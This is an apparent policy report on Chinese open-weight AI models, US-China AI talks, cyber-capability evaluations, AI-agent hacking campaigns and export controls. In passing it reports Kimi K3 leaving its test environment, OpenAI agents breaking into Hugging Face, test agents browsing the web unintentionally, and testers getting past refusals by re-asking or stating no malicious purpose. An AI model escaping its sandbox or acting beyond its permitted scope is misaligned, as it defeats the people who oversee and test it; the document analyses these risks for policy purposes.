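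In August, Alibaba published Qwen3.8's weights, its first release of weights for a Max model. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* calls this a strategic shift and notes that Moonshot and Z.ai had been trading the lead in open models while Alibaba held its best ones back. The Decoder thinks Alibaba was partly trying to draw attention away from Kimi K3. Both explanations are commercial. If the Commerce Ministry's meetings with Alibaba that summer had led to an order to close its best models, Alibaba probably could not have published this one.

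The commercial explanation has a weakness. Moonshot published another strong open model eleven days before Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, so if competition made Alibaba open its flagship in August, it had much the same reason to do so in November. The August release may have reduced its cloud sales, or officials or worries about hacking may have influenced the decision not to open Qwen4-Max. Alibaba promised smaller open models from the Qwen4 series, but as of 24 November it had given no sizes, licence or date for them, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026).

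### What a company gains by publishing

A smaller company has more to gain from giving a model away. Thorbecke observes in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* that publishing a model brings prestige and international attention, though it doesn't pay for training. Publishing also makes it harder for American companies to charge high prices for models that are only slightly better.

Moonshot also had a more immediate reason to release Kimi K3's weights. Three days after unveiling the model, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights were public, other companies could run K3 for customers Moonshot had no capacity to serve. Alibaba, which rents out computing capacity, would have seen those customers as lost sales.

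Alibaba gains from openness mainly through its smaller models. Jordamøn reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has argued that developers who run a free Qwen model locally still need cloud computing for larger jobs. The company kept publishing small models while its Max models were closed. A firm that wants to sell cloud services can reasonably do both without any instruction from Beijing.

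### Setting the dates side by side

Moonshot announced its cyber cuts on 24 October, eight days after the ministries published the draft catalogue. It must have decided on them earlier, because eight days is far too short to filter the data, train a model of about three trillion parameters, and compare it with an unfiltered version. Tencent's announcement came 19 days after the draft, also a short time to choose the training data and build a flagship model.

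The companies may well have known about the catalogue in advance. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster wrote in October that officials had been working on it since the first half of the year and had consulted the industry, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). No export licence is available for banned technology, so a developer that expected a ban on exporting attack tools would have had good reason to train a model that looked less like an attack tool. Neither Moonshot nor Tencent has given this as its reason.

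There were other reasons to act. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. In October, Tencent disclosed that agents it used to test other companies' models had browsed the web in unintended ways. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in Hong Kong in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become advanced enough to do harm.

The talks do not explain the timing any better. The cuts became public after the September meetings in New York and Washington, but Moonshot may have chosen its training data before then. Z.ai's security reviews were finished by August, before the September dialogue began. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, but a company can decide to withhold weights as late as the morning of a launch, so the timing rules out very little. None of the developers is known to have mentioned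 the talks when explaining a release.

The state-affiliated account reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration that the October announcement requires, along with the procedures for open-sourcing models and licensing them abroad. MiniMax confirmed the next day that it had registered some recent and forthcoming models for open release and foreign licensing, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. At least one company therefore treats open releases as requiring registration, which partly resolves the uncertainty about whether companies have to register them.

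The Business Times' headline calls the registration an approval, which overstates it. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) adds that the state media report identified no model versions or destination countries. The episode still suggests that officials wanted foreign users to know, within a week of the draft, that they would keep getting Chinese models.

### Revenue or instructions?

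Alibaba closed its flagship model in the spring of 2026, but DeepSeek and Moonshot kept publishing theirs. Webster therefore concluded that Alibaba was following its own strategy. An order covering the whole industry should have closed every company's best models at about the same time.

For the autumn launches, it is harder to tell whether business motives or official pressure explain what companies released. The three flagships launched between the draft and the Shenzhen summit came from companies with very different finances. Moonshot, a start-up short of computing power, published its weights. Tencent, which can draw on WeChat's billion users, promised to publish later. Alibaba, which sells cloud services, withheld its weights. Each decision fits the company's business, but officials could also have treated the companies differently, pressing Alibaba harder because Qwen is so widely used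 abroad. Neither of the other two is a company with a similar cloud business but no official contact, which would be the comparison needed to judge Alibaba's decision.

State influence is a more plausible explanation for the cuts to cyber skills than for the closed flagship. Leaving out hacking data makes a model slightly worse at something some customers want, yet at least two rival companies announced it within two weeks of each other. Revenue alone does not readily explain that. But the companies had also watched the same incidents and had the same published advice from Tse and colleagues, who recommended filtering in September. Shared worry would produce the same pattern without any instruction from the state.

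Webster suggested two signs to watch for: closed-only flagship models from laboratories that used to publish their best work, and open models with government-required limits. Alibaba fits the first only if one counts from August onward. Moonshot's and Tencent's limits look like the second, but no one has shown that the government required them. A clearer case would be if a company like Moonshot, which has too few computers to serve its own customers and strong commercial reasons to publish, announced a model and then withheld the weights.

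## Measured risks of open-weight models

The best open-weight models did about as well on hacking tests in 2026 as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Hackers linked to China already use Chinese models in real attacks, mostly against targets outside China. Washington therefore has a clear reason to raise the subject in the talks, but it is much less clear that Beijing sees these models as a threat to itself.

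### How far behind the open models are

Testers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same tasks, finding the closed model whose results are closest to the open one's, and counting the months between the two releases. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) used this method to test Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the most likely candidates for the best open-weight model at hacking when they were released.

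The first part of the test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking encryption. The easiest needed some technical background, and the hardest needed at least ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

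The second part used simulated company networks. The main one, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers, and breaking into it completely takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours for a human expert. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. The estimated lag of four to seven months therefore applies to GLM-5.2, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro was further behind on this network. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

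UK AISI treats the network results as the weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The simulated networks have no active defenders, unlike well-protected real ones. When a model gets stuck, the testers can't tell whether it lacks the hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan. They made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so they may have slightly underestimated what those models can do. They also warn that the estimate does not predict whether open models will match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

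Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index of general ability. On that index, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. For hacking alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also tested Chinese models. It placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier overall (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in general ability and with Opus 4.6 in hacking ability.

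| Tester | Open model | What it tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |
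| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |

Testers disagree on whether open models are further behind in hacking than in general. Epoch AI found that they are, while CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. The results depend heavily on the choice of tests, particularly on whether developers could have trained on the questions. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but the model did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had kept private.

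*How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. That would raise Epoch AI's estimate from four months to nearly eight, which is CAISI's figure for DeepSeek. But the analysis also notes that private tests often use open models run by outside hosting companies, and poor hosting may make the models look worse than they are. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda and cites an independent index on which the gap has stayed about the same, while the gap CAISI measures has grown. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of four to eight months.

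### What the lag leaves out

A lag measured in months is based on average scores, which can hide whether a model can do the most dangerous part of a task. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. K3 scored 32 percent, better than GLM-5.2's 24 percent, but it never reached the last stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The best American models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 flaws.

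K3 did better on The Last Ones, where it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models did so in six or seven. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, badly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

Even one success in ten attempts is useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The true rate could be well above or below 10 percent, since the estimate rests on a single success, and a real company might notice the failed attempts. But repeated attempts cost little. UK AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could run V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of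 one Opus run.

If the lag of four to seven months held for the April jump, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. Kimi K3, published in July, was not equivalent. Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 5 November, might be, because Colville reports that it came within three points of the newer Mythos 5 on one cyber test. But one score is weak evidence of equivalence, and K3's results show that an average can mislead.

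The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 was weak at hacking because Moonshot trained it on outputs from Anthropic's models, which refuse advanced hacking requests. American officials have accused Moonshot of using those outputs, but the test results cannot prove that it did. K3.1 Pro's much higher scores, which Moonshot credits to better coding data, suggest that even if refusals in closed models weakened K3, they would not hold open models back for long.

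### Safeguards that users can remove

UK AISI says a model's refusals are often easy to reverse for anyone who has its weights. CAISI warns that users who run an open model themselves can bypass its safeguards, no matter how well the safeguards resist jailbreak prompts.

Attackers may not need to remove a model's refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of the thirty openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, but none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known flaw and stated no malicious purpose. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's short tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. These results show the least a hostile user could get from the models, because CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed.

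The testers switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, but the public versions keep it on. A criminal can therefore use everything K3 can do, while the safeguards on the stronger American model would probably block a criminal's requests. For most criminals, this difference matters more than K3's lag in ability.

The evidence on biology is more limited. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured how willingly the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6 percent on a test of practical virology, compared with a human average of 22.6 percent, according to a CNAS report that the Chinese journal Wenhua Zongheng translated in September. Neither result shows that a model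 would help someone without training or a laboratory make a pathogen.

Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models for the same dangers in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), using a framework it had developed with Concordia AI. In July 2025, none of the models had crossed the early-warning line for cyberattacks, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the line for biological and chemical risks. The cyberattack result is now out of date because K3 completed a simulated attack a year later.

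### The attacks of autumn 2026

In the best-documented case, a Chinese-linked spying group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, starting on 17 October, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). Its targets included foreign ministries, telecom companies, and American defence and semiconductor firms. The group, which the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, used ARTEX, a free program that lets a language model plan and carry out break-ins. ARTEX ran mostly on a DeepSeek model, together with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

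CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers had been active inside nine organisations. It also told the news site CyberScoop that they had probably broken into about 140, as The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports. That count includes cases where the company had only moderate confidence.

A human directed the work in Chinese and supplied some of the most useful material. At one Greek government body, the agents got in with login keys that had probably not changed since 2022. Kaspersky, which studied a similar campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, found that the AI used techniques defenders already know how to detect. The main change was speed. A CrowdStrike executive said a human hacker might type 40 commands in an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

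Price helps explain why attackers choose these models. In one break-in, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the rates UK AISI estimated for its own runs, those tokens would cost about $17 with V4-Pro and $1,190 with Opus. The actual bill would depend on the DeepSeek version and on how much text the agents wrote. Either sum is small for a government, but the difference would matter to a petty criminal attacking hundreds of targets.

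Other groups, including extortion gangs, have also used ARTEX. An FBI alert of 13 November lists attacks on South Korean financial companies that exposed data on about 67,000 people, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that CrowdStrike thinks a single person in China probably carried out those attacks.

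None of this shows that publishing weights made the attacks possible. CrowdStrike did not say whether Vapor Panda ran DeepSeek on its own computers or paid for DeepSeek's API. Amazon found ARTEX users stealing access keys for AI services and using them to pay for further attacks, which suggests some users relied on hosted models. A hosting company can close such an account even if the model's weights are public.

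### Is Bessent right about Chinese models?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that any AI-based attack seen today comes from Chinese models and that these models are dangerous, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. His claim about the source of attacks is false as worded, because OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face in July.

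Some attackers combine American and Chinese products. Deepwatch, a security company, describes a campaign by suspected Chinese state hackers against government systems in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. The hackers used DeepSeek for reasoning and Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out commands. ARTEX can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

A weaker version of the claim has good support. The FBI examined ARTEX installations that attackers controlled and found that Chinese models were the most common, with DeepSeek's Flash models well ahead. The bureau attributes this to the models' ability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards when a user describes an attack as security testing. But these were users of one tool, written by a Chinese engineer and popular with Chinese-speaking hackers, who might prefer Chinese models anyway, so the finding is weak evidence about attackers elsewhere.

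Loss of control is also a problem for both kinds of model: Kimi K3 left its test environment during a UK AISI test.

Bessent's exaggeration could weaken his position in the talks. A Chinese negotiator can answer it by citing the Hugging Face break-in, which Chinese officials have good reason to remember because TC260's framework describes a very similar event. The FBI's findings would be harder to dismiss. In the same interview, Bessent said that America's best defence was to keep its own laboratories at the frontier. The US can do this without any concession from China, which makes a Chinese limit on open weights look less urgent.

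### What a short lag means for the talks

With a lag of four to seven months, the two governments would have very little time to negotiate over a danger after it first appeared in a closed model. They agreed in May 2026 to hold a dialogue and held its first round in September. In those four months, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Moonshot published Kimi K3. An agreement reached after testers found a dangerous ability in a closed model would probably come too late for the first open model that had it. To make a difference, the two sides would have to settle in advance what developers must do when a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability.

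A slow testing process could use up the same months. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of K3 a week after its launch and four days before Moonshot released the weights, which would be enough time to issue a warning but hardly enough to negotiate.

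The lag between closed models and comparable open ones also helps American defenders more than Chinese ones. UK AISI describes it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. American companies with access to Mythos can look for their own flaws before a comparable open model arrives. Chinese defenders mostly cannot, because Anthropic's strongest models are closed to them. An open Chinese model may be the first tool of that strength that a hospital in Chengdu can get, so a longer lag would leave the hospital exposed to closed American models with nothing to prepare with. Delaying open models would therefore hurt China more than the United States, unless the Americans offered access or information in return.

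Limits on open release would do little to stop Vapor Panda. If the group works for the Chinese state, it could get weights privately from a Chinese developer. Limits would do more against extortion gangs and lone hackers, but an American official who used the October attacks to justify them would be citing the attackers least likely to be affected. If those attackers use hosted services, Washington could ask DeepSeek to close accounts that hackers use, which is a much smaller request and easier to grant.

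### Does Beijing see a threat to itself?

In at least one documented case, a hacker in Zhuhai, in southern China, used a DeepSeek model to find and attack weak systems in three countries, including China and Malaysia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*. He took some data but did not gain full control of any target. The campaign shows that an open Chinese model can be used to attack Chinese networks, but its limited effect would give Beijing little reason to change its policy.

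There may be many more such attacks. Most of the public evidence comes from American companies and agencies, which presumably see far less of what happens on Chinese networks than on their customers' networks. A lack of reported Chinese victims is therefore weak evidence that there are few.

Chinese officials have expressed some concern. In October, for example, the Commerce Ministry warned about attacks on critical infrastructure. Moonshot and Tencent have also removed some hacking abilities from their latest models. But the two models that China's security minister named as dangers in September were closed American ones. The test results support his choice, since the best American models were still well ahead of K3 that summer.

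Some Chinese commentators reject the American concern. Wenhua Zongheng's editors introduced the CNAS report by calling its list of threats a way of lobbying Washington to suppress China. That is one journal's view and doesn't show what ministers think, but an American warning about open models would have to overcome the same suspicion. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that American policy follows a fear of losing the race, even though tests keep showing China behind. If so, better measurements alone will not persuade either government.

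The measurements give Beijing more reason to worry about future models than current ones. K3 could break into a small, undefended network in about one in ten attempts. An open model that did so reliably would be as available to criminals in China as to anyone in the United States, and nobody could recall it. Chinese officials could reach that conclusion from their own tests, without relying on American negotiators' claims.

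## American pressure on Chinese AI policy

The United States has restricted the chips that Chinese developers can buy or rent, threatened sanctions over distillation, removed DeepSeek from government systems and ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its best models. None of these measures requires a Chinese developer to stop publishing weights. In public statements about the measures, neither government has offered to trade one for a change in what China lets its companies release, though officials could have done so privately. The newest measure, a November 2026 rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, would be the easiest to trade because Washington can grant or refuse each licence separately.

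### Chips to buy and chips to rent

Washington has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, also barred exporters from sending such chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not specify whether renting out computing time counted. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and Chinese companies rented time there on chips they could not lawfully buy. In May 2025 BIS warned that training a model for a Chinese company could be a sign of forbidden military use but did not ban the practice outright, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

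Trump loosened controls on chip sales in December 2025, when he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Chinese orders have been weak, apparently because Beijing wants companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers instead. An offer of more H200s would therefore win few concessions from Beijing.

The November rule restricts Chinese companies' access to rented computing power. BIS (2026) announced it four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and it took effect on the day of the meeting. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the data centre will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also applies to chips already installed if the operator later starts renting them to Chinese customers, according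 to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it also covers computing used to train models for Chinese companies, so a Chinese developer can't avoid the rule by paying a Singaporean firm to do the training.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 750 of them would do about 3 × 10¹⁷ a second if a training run achieved 40 percent of that speed. At that rate, the invented developer Lantern would need almost a year to train its model, which took about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A run the size of China's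 largest, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would take more than two years. Lantern could not avoid the limit by renting 700 chips in each of ten data centres to train one model, because the centres would have to share the workload and BIS adds up the capacity of centres that do.

The rule could substantially delay Chinese releases. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a Reuters report that GLM-5.5, the next model from Z.ai (Zhipu), was already behind schedule in late November and could slip into 2027 because of the rule. A person familiar with Moonshot said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. Fewer new open models would then appear on Hugging Face, even if Chinese policy on publishing them did not change.

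Beijing protested, as it had when Washington tightened its chip rules in June. In Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Ministry says the rule departs from the two presidents' consensus, and it threatens countermeasures if the United States persists. The Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion. Neither ministry mentioned open-weight models in its quoted response. A day later, Xi gave Trump a rare welcome at the airport in Shenzhen. In a Bloomberg article carried by The Straits Times, Natixis economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that Beijing blames the new controls on divisions within the administration and so has a reason to stay close to the president.

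### Would Beijing pay for computing?

The timetable gives American negotiators something specific to offer. In guidance issued on 1 December, BIS said some operators already serving Chinese customers need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and promised to review requests case by case. BIS could, for example, approve a request from a data centre in Malaysia on condition that Moonshot lets testers examine its next model before publishing it.

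The same officials could also handle both halves of the exchange. BIS writes export rules and usually answers to the commerce secretary, but its press release describes this one as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also leads the AI talks. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* cites a Politico report that he had pushed the rule through.

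But this trade would be awkward for both sides. Washington would give Moonshot the computing power to build a stronger model in exchange for a say over how it releases that model. If the tests found something alarming and Moonshot released the model anyway, the Americans would be worse off than if they had refused the licence. Chinese developers want the chips, but their government would have to change its policy to get them, and it wants the developers to switch to Chinese hardware. Separate bargains with each company would avoid this problem, if Beijing allowed them.

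An American promise might not last, either. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that selling computing as a service fell outside its rules. BIS had also lobbied for a law giving it power over such sales, but Congress has not passed one. If a court struck down the rule, Beijing would get relief from it without making the concessions it had been asked for. An analyst at the International Crisis Group also expects Democrats to press for stricter chip controls when the new Congress meets in January. Chinese negotiators therefore have good reason to discount any promise of leniency that depends on Trump alone.

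### Distillation and the threat of sanctions

The distillation dispute would exist even if Chinese companies published no weights. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times, presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then used the examples to further train one of Alibaba's open Qwen models. A developer pays the American company once for each answer and can reuse it in every later model.

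Distillation is legal in itself and companies outside China also do it, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of taking American laboratories' intellectual property on an industrial scale. In September, Anthropic said it had disrupted distillation by several Chinese developers, including Z.ai and Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation.

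American Commerce officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July, according to three people who described the exchange to Reuters, which first reported it in November. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitment, according to an American official. This was still more than Beijing is publicly known to have said in answer to any complaint about open weights. The two sides had thus discussed Chinese AI practice before the first formal round of talks in September, and outsiders did not hear about it for four months. This makes the lack of public reports of complaints about open weights even weaker evidence that nobody has raised them.

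On 23 July Bessent threatened to sanction companies whose distillation amounted to theft and to place them on the Entity List. American suppliers need a licence to send controlled goods and technology to a listed company, but the list does not restrict Americans from downloading that company's models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI. Washington Has a Different Plan*, a 2026 article relaying Axios, therefore wrongly describes a listing as a way to block American access to a laboratory's models. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai in January 2025, but Z.ai kept publishing weights, and Amazon's cloud still offers its models.

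In March 2025 the department also listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, alleging that it had developed large models for military purposes, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. The academy said the decision had no factual basis, and the Foreign Ministry called such lists an abuse.

On 19 October 2026, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities for theft of trade secrets, not distillation. The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) identifies them as Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, founded by a former Google engineer; a venture capital firm that had funded it; and three related entities. No sanction on a major developer for distillation is publicly known. Reuters wrote a month after the October sanctions that Washington had stopped short of punishing Chinese AI companies, which is too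 sweeping given those sanctions and the listings.

Washington could offer to drop the threat of sanctions, and the obvious request in return would be for Beijing to police distillation. According to one of Reuters' sources, Chinese developers have already asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its outputs. The ministry could answer with a rule that satisfied the Americans and left every developer free to publish model weights.

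Such a rule might still give Washington part of what it would want from a limit on open weights. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up. If so, stopping it would make Chinese models, including open ones, fall further behind and give American defenders more time to prepare. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disagreed, also crediting engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The size of the effect remains uncertain, because the official has an obvious interest in blaming distillation and the other two may have an interest in playing it down.

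### Keeping Chinese models out of American systems

On the day of those sanctions, the Department of Homeland Security made public a late-July order removing DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies' systems. Agencies must also remove outside products developed with DeepSeek's models and may not buy new ones. The department said in its notice that DeepSeek's servers are in China and that Chinese authorities could access sensitive American data, according to Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*. This is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's own app and API, but a much weaker reason to avoid running a copy of the weights on an agency's own computers, which need not send anything to China. An American government worried only about data would therefore prefer Chinese models to be open.

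Private companies remain free to use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customer service on Qwen, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor built one of its models on a version of Kimi. In November, three people told Reuters that the administration was considering a rule that would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes the plan as a way to discourage the use of Chinese models without imposing restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support inside the administration.

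Congress may want further restrictions. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report with 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. They also found that no American open-weight models match Chinese ones on price and performance, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A company that lost access to Qwen might therefore have to pay much more for a closed American model.

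Beijing's response to the DeepSeek order is the clearest public link between an American measure and the talks. The Commerce Ministry demanded that Washington revoke the order and said it hoped the United States would make full use of the China-US AI dialogue. In effect, China asked for the dialogue to cover restrictions on its models. It complained that Chinese companies were being treated unfairly and offered nothing in exchange. But an American negotiator could reply that Chinese models would be more welcome if outsiders had tested them first.

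That reply would be weak if only the federal government's business were at stake, because a Chinese developer earns nothing when an agency downloads free weights, and few agencies would buy API access from it. Access to American businesses is worth more. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers to many models, were Chinese. Businesses that start with free weights may later pay for the hosted version.

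Washington could also set its own conditions without bargaining with Beijing. MacCarthy proposes that American cloud companies and sites like Hugging Face host foreign open models only if the models have passed safety tests. Moonshot would then have a commercial reason to submit Kimi for testing, whatever Chinese law required. But the condition would apply only to those hosts, so Moonshot could still put the weights on a site in another country before the tests were finished. It might be less willing to do so if it would lose American customers.

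### The June order on Fable and Mythos

American companies do not officially offer their AI models in China, and Beijing has not approved any of them. Many Chinese researchers and engineers use the models anyway through foreign proxies. MacCarthy writes that the authorities tolerated this until the summer of 2026, when they told users to remove Anthropic's models, citing security flaws.

On 12 June the Commerce Department went further than the companies' own limits and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular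 frontier model.

The reason for the order is disputed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details, but that the company understood officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Press reports and MacCarthy connect the order to fears of Chinese hacking. The order applied equally to users in Canada and in Beijing, so it was poorly designed to put pressure on China in particular.

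The episode showed Chinese officials how quickly Washington could withdraw a closed model worldwide. MacCarthy expects this to make other countries reluctant to rely only on American models. Open-weight models don't carry this risk, so Chinese developers benefit without changing anything.

A more useful offer would be to give Chinese defenders access to a model like Mythos so that they could find flaws in hospital and power network systems before attackers did. Beijing's worries about Mythos suggest that it would value this. The offer would also answer the objection that delaying open models leaves Chinese defenders with nothing comparable. But the same access would help Chinese hackers find flaws in American systems, which is what the administration fears. It is also unclear whether the administration's framework for frontier models, which it has not published, rules out sharing them with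 foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

The United States could share software flaws with China without giving it access to Mythos. Trump's June order on AI security set up a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies look for flaws, confirm them and distribute fixes. Giving China some of those findings early would be a smaller concession than access to the model, particularly for software that both countries use. It would also be less valuable to China, which would have to trust the United States not to keep the most useful flaws for itself.

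### Did chip controls encourage open release?

By leaving Chinese developers short of chips, American pressure may have unintentionally encouraged them to publish their models' weights. A developer short of chips can't serve many paying customers, but if it publishes its weights, foreign cloud companies can run the model on their own chips. The developer then gains users and a reputation it could not have gained with its own hardware. Moonshot fits this account well, since it published Kimi K3's weights soon after running out of computing capacity.

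The rival explanation is that Chinese companies would have published their models even without American chip controls, because a free model helps a little-known company win users. Meta published its Llama models even though export controls did not limit its chip purchases. Researchers at Tsinghua University working with Zhipu released the weights of a large model, GLM-130B, in August 2022, two months before the first broad American chip controls. But that is only one case, and nearly every important Chinese open model came out after October 2022, so there is little evidence from before the controls for comparison.

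Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Lin, says that Moonshot and Alibaba both rely more than other Chinese developers on foreign data centres with Nvidia chips. Yet Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November, while Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November and kept its weights private. Dependence on foreign chips can't by itself explain whether a company publishes its weights. Alibaba's cloud business explains the difference better. Chinese companies probably publish models at all because they want to win users, though the shortage of chips may help explain why a company like Moonshot publishes its best one.

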